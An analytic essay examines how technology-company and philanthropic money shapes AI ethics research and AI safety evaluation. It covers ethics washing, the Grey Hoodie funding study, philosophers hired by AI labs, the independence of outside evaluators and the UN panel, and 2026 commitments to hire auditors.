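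Google also employed ethics researchers. One of the best known, Timnit Gebru, left in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru said that Google fired her. Google employees called it "a retaliatory fire" that followed "unprecedented research censorship", VentureBeat reported. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work, that Gebru had set conditions for staying, and that the company had accepted her resignation. Both sides agree that the dispute began with the paper, which was about a technology central to Google's business. By Gebru's account, she is the kind of person Elliott had looked for among bioethicists in 2010, someone who suffered for telling powerful people an unwelcome truth.

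### The charge of ethics washing

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, belonged to a group of 52 experts whom the European Commission had asked to write ethics guidelines for AI. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that 23 members came from companies and three more from industry associations, while only four were experts in ethics. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, identifying people by facial recognition, and AI that conceals that it is AI.

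The guidelines came out in April 2019 without the words "red lines" or "non-negotiable". Metzinger said that industry members had pushed for the deletion. Ursula Pachl, who represented a European consumer organization in the group, agreed and named the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment. Metzinger called this ethics washing, meaning that companies keep an ethical debate going to postpone or prevent laws.

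Two members with different backgrounds gave the same account of the red lines, so it is probably right. But lobbyists were not responsible for everything Metzinger disliked. A section on the long-term risks of very capable AI was also removed, and Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, had threatened to leave the group if it stayed. Bergmann, who helped write the red lines, worked for a company. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger wrote that he was not proud of the guidelines but thought they were the best in the world on the subject.

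There is some evidence for the delay he described. The group was also supposed to recommend laws, but it suspended that discussion in November 2018 because it feared the guidelines would be late. This suited companies that wanted no new laws, whether or not any of them planned it. In 2024 the EU passed a binding AI Act that bans social scoring, so the ethics debate at most postponed that ban.

Metzinger also counted Facebook's Munich institute as ethics washing. He urged universities to take the debate "out of the hands of the industry", according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019). But the Munich institute was part of a university, so moving the debate to universities would not by itself end corporate funding.

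Rodrigo Ochigame made a broader accusation in the Intercept article. Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, under its director Joichi Ito, and left in August 2019 over Ito's financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Ochigame distinguished three ways to govern a technology: voluntary principles, laws that require technical adjustments, and laws that restrict or ban its use. Companies can accept the first two, Ochigame argued, and "ethical AI" research helps them avoid the third. By the end of 2019 four American cities had banned facial recognition, while Microsoft was lobbying in Washington state for a milder law that would require tests for bias.

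Ochigame's best evidence is about the Partnership on AI. In late 2018 its staff were preparing a statement on a California bill that would end cash bail and expand the use of algorithms to help decide who stays in jail before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed any such use. They thought the draft treated the algorithms' unfairness as a technical problem that better data could solve, and they urged Ito to quit the Partnership. The lab remained a member, but Ito complained to a hedge fund billionaire that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say". That private remark is strong evidence because Ito was one of the people Ochigame was accusing. Ochigame also recalls a meeting at which Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, discussed how AI ethics had become "whitewashing". Neither man responded to requests for comment.

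Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, had answered the general charge a few months earlier. She conceded to VentureBeat that people might see the organization as "a fig leaf for industry", but said that AI researchers had founded it, not public relations departments, and that companies could not veto work that made them look bad. The Partnership's work on bail gives her some support. In an April 2019 analysis, it concluded that the algorithms were not ready to replace cash bail and called for suspending their use. Ochigame thought that criticism of these tools did the founding companies little harm, since none of them sold such tools.

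Facial recognition was a harder test, because several of them did sell it. The digital rights group Access Now, which wanted a ban on using the technology for mass surveillance, left the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year. It wrote that it had not found that membership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". Lyons told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes a lot of time. Voluntary commitments can also be short-lived. Access Now's *AI Action Summit* noted that in February 2025 Google revised the principles that had barred it from using AI for weapons and surveillance.

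Ochigame's broadest claim is that most well-funded work on ethical AI serves the tech lobby's agenda, but Ochigame did not count that work. The MIT-Harvard fund is a partial counterexample. It paid for the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts to hire a policy lawyer, and Etulain and colleagues credit the group's campaign with contributing to eight local bans on face surveillance. So the fund that Ochigame criticized had also financed work toward the kind of restrictive law that Ochigame wanted. But universities got 80% of the fund's money, and advocacy groups got 5%. The changes inside companies that grantees could identify were mostly adjustments, such as Amazon's adoption of bias tests that Oxford researchers had proposed. Ochigame's theory would predict that companies accept such changes. Some grantees said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from describing what else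 companies had changed. Elliott's friends who worked as consultants had told him the same thing in 2002.

The article is more persuasive about how companies influence which questions researchers study. Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist at Microsoft, was lead author on a 2012 paper that arguably founded the study of algorithmic fairness. She told Ochigame that she had long been concerned about discriminatory advertising, but that Microsoft managers had encouraged the work because the company was building an advertising system and wanted to avoid regulatory problems with it. Ochigame did not doubt her honesty, and her work may well also have helped people who face discrimination. As with Eli Lilly's task force on rationing, a company can benefit from honest research simply by supporting work on the questions that suit it.

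Some critics went on to dismiss ethics itself. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020) agrees that ethics washing is real and growing, but she objects to "ethics bashing", in which people treat moral philosophy as nothing more than ethics boards and company codes. She sees it as a way of examining competing policies, including the policy of having an ethics board. This seems right. Metzinger's red lines are moral claims, and so is Ochigame's objection to jailing people because of a risk score, so neither critic could do without ethics. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026) warned that criticism of AI can also become a way for people to avoid responsibility for the values these systems embody. None of this helps an outsider tell which company-funded work is sincere, so Elliott's show dog problem remains.

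### Counting the ties

Metzinger and Ochigame described institutions they had worked in. Mohamed Abdalla, a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, and Moustafa Abdalla, a medical student at Harvard, tried to measure how widespread company funding was. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), they examined the 267 tenure-track research faculty in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They used public CVs and websites to see who had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies. They also recorded a broader measure of ties to the companies that included funding for doctoral or postdoctoral work and any past job, consultancy or internship.

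| Faculty group | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible share of whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct funding, all computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% to 73% |
| Direct funding, AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% to 74% |
| Direct funding, at least one AI ethics paper | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% to 71% |
| Any tie, all computer science | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47% to 91% |
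| Any tie, AI | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56% to 93% |
| Any tie, at least one AI ethics paper | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65% to 98% |

The last column shows the range of possible percentages, from counting every unknown case as a no to counting every one as a yes. Of the 49 professors with an AI ethics paper, 19 had direct company funding, 14 apparently did not, and 16 were unknown. The funded professors make up 58% of the known cases, but the true figure for all 49 could be from 39% to 71%. Even this range assumes the 14 had listed all their funding, and the authors acknowledge that some may have left awards off their CVs.

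The share with direct funding was also 58% among AI faculty in general, so people who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have it. The gap was larger for ties of any kind, at 97% for ethics authors and 88% for AI faculty. At the 88% rate, 29 of the 33 known ethics authors would have had a tie, and 32 did. A difference of three people is too small to show that companies were seeking out ethicists. Most of these people were also not ethicists in Elliott's sense, since a computer scientist needed only one recent paper on the ethics or social effects of AI to qualify.

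The study measures ties and does not test whether they changed anyone's conclusions. It treats a small award from years ago, perhaps for unrelated work, the same as a large current grant. An old award with no conditions gives a company little of the direct control that seemed to matter in drug trials. Abdalla and Abdalla say that they cannot prove companies intend to influence academics, and that they are not questioning the integrity of individual researchers. They believe that industry money distorts research whatever the intention, but their evidence comes from other fields.

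Their figures on journals and conferences bear more directly on who directs the debate. Of 17 opinion pieces on AI's social effects in the journals Nature and Science, ten had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to these companies. At NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, all but one of the ethics workshops from 2015 to 2019 had an organizer with a current or recent company affiliation. The exception featured AI chiefs from big banks. Google also sponsored FAccT, the main conference on fairness in computing, in each of the three years they checked.

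The computer scientist Rediet Abebe explained at NeurIPS in 2020 why such figures might matter. According to VentureBeat, she said that one person may be able to keep funding separate from research, but if many people take money from the same source, the community will shift toward work that serves that source. This is plausible, and it could happen without anyone being dishonest. Testing her claim would require comparing the topics that funded and unfunded researchers choose, which the Grey Hoodie study did not do.

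### Tobacco and bioethics

The study's main comparison is with the tobacco industry. In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer reached the public, cigarette makers published an open letter promising to cooperate with health experts and set up a research fund that later became the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the council was boasting of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. But the people who controlled the money, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and looked for research that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. The study's title alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which the tobacco company Philip Morris searched for European scientists who might speak against rules on secondhand smoke.

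Abdalla and Abdalla argue that funding academics helped tobacco companies look responsible, influence universities, affect which questions scientists asked, and find sympathetic academics, and that it could do the same for technology companies. They admit that the analogy is imperfect. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal documents that revealed their motives, and no comparable documents exist for technology companies. Technology companies are also widely thought to have done more good than harm. To their credit, Abdalla and Abdalla say they chose tobacco partly because of readers' "negative gut reaction" to its funding of research, but that reaction is not evidence about Google.

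In one respect, AI ethics resembles bioethics more than it resembles tobacco research. Independent researchers could show that the tobacco industry's scientists were wrong about whether smoking causes cancer, because that is a factual question, but no experiment can show that an ethicist is wrong to approve of facial recognition. Elliott had raised this difficulty about auditing moral advice.

On conflicts of interest, the study's authors cite articles from Public Health Ethics and the Journal of Bioethical Inquiry, and they endorse the view that cutting financial ties matters more than disclosing them. Elliott made much the same argument against disclosure in 2002, but neither the study nor Ochigame's article mentions him. The best-known comparison for company-funded AI ethics is with tobacco, and Elliott is connected to it only by the similarity of his argument.

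According to VentureBeat, the study's 2020 version also suggested that researchers consider making AI ethics a separate field from computer science, as bioethics is separate from medicine and biology. The recommendations published in 2021 call more generally for a discussion of the field's future and its dealings with industry. They also call for researchers to list all their funding online and for universities to set policies on company money.

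Making AI ethics a separate field might free ethicists from depending on colleagues who need company grants, but it would not necessarily keep company money out. Bioethics, the field Elliott criticizes, is separate and still took money from drug companies. Abdalla and Abdalla address this problem more directly by saying that people who study a technology's effects on society should be financially independent of its makers. That standard is hard to meet. Mohamed Abdalla disclosed that he had been an intern at Google and that one of his funders, Toronto's Vector Institute, received about a third of its funding from large technology companies.

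## AI companies, philosophers and outside evaluators, 2024 to 2026

Google had employed ethics researchers such as Timnit Gebru before 2021, but by 2026 several AI companies were also hiring academic philosophers. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* names Amanda Askell at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Iason Gabriel and Henry Shevlin at Google DeepMind. It also quotes a remark in The Economist that "there seems to be no shortage of work for philosophers of AI". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has claimed that "hundreds of moral philosophers" worked on the rules for ChatGPT. In June 2026 Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said it was a great time for philosophers because the company had "just hired a whole bunch of them", according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026).

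Some of this work bears directly on the product. Anthropic directs Claude's behavior with a document it calls a constitution, which draws on sources including Immanuel Kant, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Developers also have to decide whether a model should follow strict rules, such as never lying, or weigh harms against benefits in each case. It makes sense to ask philosophers about that choice, because they have argued about it for centuries.

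Shevlin's appointment shows how such a job can overlap with a university career. Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role* reported that DeepMind gave him the title "Philosopher" from May 2026, to work on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for artificial general intelligence. He remains an associate director of a Cambridge research center on AI, and he cofounded Britain's first master's programs in AI ethics. His CV (Shevlin, 2026) lists his DeepMind and Cambridge posts at the top. His one-page profile (Shevlin, 2026) also lists a $50,000 research gift from Google for work on AI, empathy and human-AI relationships, as well as appearances on the BBC and Sky News.

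Elliott objected to this mixing of roles in 2001, because students and audiences assume that no company is paying the expert. Shevlin is open about who pays him, which deals with part of that objection. There is no sign that the money has changed his views. It is also hard to say which views Google would prefer, and so what bias to look for in this research. If chatbots seemed conscious, customers might become more attached to them, but people might also demand legal protection for them.

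Philosophers usually give two reasons for accepting such work: they may be able to make a difference, and someone worse may take the job if they refuse. Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues reply in *When There's no Fun in Funding*, a June 2026 post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, that this reasoning is a slippery slope because it could justify helping with almost anything. Their objection is too quick, because the reasoning could be sound for writing a chatbot's rules but not for designing a weapon, depending on what the philosopher can change.

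Oisín Keohane, a philosopher at Dundee, gave a more mixed answer when The Irish Times asked him whether philosophy could make AI ethical. He said that anyone presenting philosophy as a guarantee was "overselling it", but that the question was "no longer merely academic". According to the University of Dundee's *From Dundee to Claude's constitution* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic had refused to let the US government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. So a company will sometimes turn down a powerful customer over a stated principle, though it is unclear whether Anthropic's philosophers had any say in that decision.

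Other observers think AI companies hire philosophers for show. In Netopia's *Philosophy Alibi* (2026), a columnist imagines companies answering every complaint about surveillance or killer robots by saying that they have hired philosophers. The columnist is raising Elliott's show dog problem again, and offers no more evidence than he had about what the philosophers do.

### Grants from donors

Universities also receive money for this kind of research, and some of the larger recent gifts came from philanthropists. Weinberg (2026) reported in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* that the foundation Good Ventures had given the London School of Economics $5.3 million for a research group that will mainly study the challenges of transformative AI. The University of Toronto started an Artificial Consciousness Initiative with a large grant from the charity Longview Philanthropy. Longview is linked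 to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money.

Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Some donors with AI shares have moved them into charitable vehicles, so they can no longer profit personally, but their charities will have more to give away if the company does well.

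Weinberg mentions no role for either donor in the research, and the Toronto group says it does not assume that AI systems are or will be conscious. But both groups are hiring postdoctoral researchers, so the gifts affect which subjects young philosophers can be paid to work on, even if the donors have no say in the research.

### Ethics washing as a failure of institutions

Herzog and her colleagues think it is a mistake to treat ethics washing mainly as something individual researchers should avoid. They describe an assistant professor of law who declines to be the ethics adviser on a surveillance project because its aims conflict with human rights. Months later she learns that the project has won its grant with an application that listed her as the adviser. She complains to the grant agency, which doesn't reply. In another example, a doctoral student joins a team that includes a large technology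 firm. The team has promised to carry out his recommendations, but his colleagues dispute or ignore them.

Sarah acted as an honest person should, but it made no difference. In other cases, the people involved may not notice a problem. A company might fund a professorship because it expects a scandal, without telling the applicants, or fund a research group for years while the group happens not to study the most sensitive questions. Herzog and colleagues argue that a university could notice such a pattern by looking at a whole field, but that its managers have little reason to look because they welcome the money and prestige.

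Their diagnosis is good, but they define ethics washing as something commercial actors do, which is too narrow to cover Sarah's problem with a grant agency. The philosopher Paula Boddington described a similar case in a comment on the post. Almost 20 years earlier, she had taken an ethics job on an EU-funded genomics project and found that the research was already under way and she had nothing to do. The project had created the post to improve its chances of funding. She stayed for three years, inventing tasks, because she had a family to support. A funder that requires an ethicist but never checks what the ethicist did will encourage this, whether or not a company is involved.

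Herzog and her colleagues propose that researchers agree on which work to refuse, so that each knows the others won't do it either. This might work for extreme projects. It probably won't work for the jobs that AI companies now offer, because philosophers disagree about whether that work is wrong, and a company needs only a few who think it is fine.

Ciurria (2026), a philosopher who works on disability, quotes Herzog's group in *From Bioethics to AI Ethics*, a blog post from August. Ciurria argues that the best-known and best-funded bioethicists defend ideas that suit the rich, such as selecting embryos to avoid disability, and that billionaires now recruit AI ethicists for the same purpose. In Ciurria's account, companies hire ethicists to approve products and dismiss those who point out serious risks, as Google did with Gebru.

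Ciurria does not mention Elliott and makes a different argument. Elliott traced payments from drug companies to particular people and centers, while Ciurria is mostly concerned with which moral views become prominent. A view's prominence is weak evidence that a company paid for it, since many philosophers defend embryo selection without any company paying them to. Ciurria also calls it ridiculous to suppose that technology companies have a real interest in ethics. Someone who starts from that assumption will count every hired ethicist as further evidence for it, whatever the ethicist achieves.

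### Does the ethics office have power?

Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, offer a way to identify ethics washing. They define it as signaling a commitment to ethics without acting in line with it, a definition based on behavior because outsiders can observe behavior but not intentions. They then ask whether a company's ethics office has power, meaning it can get other parts of the company to do things they would not otherwise do.

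They draw on organization theory to set three conditions for an office to have power. It must help the company cope with uncertainty, for example about how a design decision will affect users. It must be hard to replace. It must also be central, meaning that other units depend on its work. Removing an office that meets all three conditions to some degree would seriously disrupt the company. An office that fails any of them is merely symbolic, even if its members are sincere and thoughtful.

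Their main example, Google's 2019 advisory council, fails badly. Its members were unpaid outsiders who were to meet four times a year. Developers were free to ignore their recommendations, and no team needed the council's agreement to finish its work. When Google dissolved the council after nine days, the company was somewhat embarrassed, but its research continued as before.

Philosophers who write a model's constitution would probably do better, since the company uses their text to shape the product and few other employees could write it. But they might have power only over how the model behaves, while others decide whether to release it and whom to sell it to.

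The test partly addresses the show dog problem, which Elliott had treated as nearly hopeless. Outsiders can find out whether an office's advice is binding and whether its members can be dismissed at will, but it is harder for them to learn how often the office has stopped something. Biddle and colleagues cite a 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns to anyone but their employers.

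An ethics office can also have power but use it only on small questions. H. Mustafa Akyol argues, in an essay introduced in The Philosopher's *Your Sunday Read* (2026), that institutions turn thinkers into people who apply an existing framework and stop asking whether it is legitimate. A company may give an ethics office a central role because the office's staff never ask whether the company should be building the product.

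### Who pays the evaluators

Outside evaluators are organizations other than the developer that test AI models or audit safety practices. They are supposed to provide a check that employees cannot. Twelve of them belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which published an open letter in late 2026 about "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside AI companies much as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. In the letter, the forum asked the companies to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent".

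In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) asked whether the forum's members meet that standard. He traced their money and staff and found that all but a few belong to a network that grew through donations from effective altruists. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and give to charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI program at Longview, the charity behind the Toronto grant. Rajiv Dattani was a founding adviser to Transluce and is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, which tests what advanced models can do.

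Bak-Coleman holds the field to METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which tells staff to write down the full details of any potential conflict, imagine publishing them, and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". He asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell and that charities funded by oil investors had set up the evaluators. He expects people to reply that some donors have given up their stakes and that former employees have sold their shares or changed their minds. He answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, and that the public has to be able to trust it.

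METR's question is a good one, and it is fair to ask it about a whole organization's donors, although the policy was written for the staff on a particular assessment. But Bak-Coleman's evidence, which he does not present as exhaustive, is of connections, and he does not identify a test result that the money changed. The oil comparison also assumes that the money would bias evaluators in only one direction. An investor in Anthropic may want its models to look safe, while a charity founded on the fear that AI could destroy humanity, a fear Bak-Coleman counts among "crank claims", may expect evaluators to find danger. Donors could therefore give evaluators a reason to exaggerate risks or to play them down, and sometimes the same donor could do both.

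### The UN panel

The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI with forty experts. Countries negotiating its creation disagreed about how much influence governments should have, but there was wide agreement that it had to be independent of big technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (July 2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues looked for rules that would secure the panel's independence. The panel named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It gave no amounts or conditions and no declarations of its members' interests, whereas the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations. The critics wrote that these omissions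 were "not evidence of capture". They asked for full declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest and rules on when members must step aside.

They also noticed that the panel warned against relying on AI developers to assess their own systems, but then based many of its statements about AI's abilities on evidence from developers and groups close to them. This seems to me the more serious problem, because a panel whose members had no financial ties would still have it.

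In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". That acknowledgment supports the request for declarations, but it does not show that the panel changed a finding. Tech Policy Press, which published the July criticism, disclosed that it had also received Omidyar money. In that case, at least, a grant did not stop a publication from criticizing another body with the same funder.

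### Repeating a test

Evaluators have an advantage over the consultants Elliott criticizes because other people can repeat their tests. If an evaluator reports that a model completed 30 of 100 hacking tasks, someone else can give the same model the same tasks and count again. Nobody can run a test like this for the opinion that a chatbot companion is bad for lonely people's dignity.

Repeating a test will expose a false count but not a poor choice of tasks. An evaluator who wants to please a developer can pick tasks the model is likely to fail, give it too few attempts, or publish only the reassuring results. The usual checks of method missed a similar bias in the drug trials that Cochrane reviewed. Evaluators also have to interpret their results. Deciding whether a model that completes 30 of 100 hacking tasks is too dangerous to release is partly a moral judgment, and an evaluator who makes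 it is in much the same position as an ethicist.

The other difference puts evaluators at a disadvantage. An ethicist can criticize cloning without a cloning company's help, but much AI testing requires access that only the developer can give. Anyone can pay to use a released model, but an evaluator needs permission to test an unreleased one, switch off its safeguards or read internal records. A company can therefore put pressure on an evaluator it has never paid, because the evaluator may fear that it won't be invited back after a harsh report. Nuclear inspectors don't have this worry, since they work for the government that licenses the plant. Embedded AI evaluators would have it unless a law guaranteed their access.

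Employees who talk to evaluators can come under pressure too. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

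A company can have good reasons to control what its staff send to outsiders, even those it has invited in. Whether OpenAI was right in this case depends on what the three employees shared and what they had permission to share. But even if its account is accurate, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell METR, and an evaluator cannot easily know what people leave out.

### Auditors by December 31

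In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI with the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord contained four commitments but no dates. On December 3 the companies agreed that by the end of the year each would set up its own safety team and bring in an outside auditor, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

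The companies will therefore hire their own auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments with deadlines, but none specifies who must pay the auditor, what would disqualify one, or whether the public will see the results. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for auditors to finish. Presumably each company will pay the firm it picks, as drug companies pay for-profit review boards.

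The deadlines are also in an odd order. The companies are to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31, 2027, a month after they hire the auditors, so the auditors may start work before there are any standards to apply. The companies will also write these standards themselves, whereas an accountant who audits a company's books applies rules that the company did not write. The Jerusalem Post adds that each company "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the same January date. Such a committee could insist on choosing the auditor and receiving the report directly, which would at least take that choice away from the managers whose work is under review.
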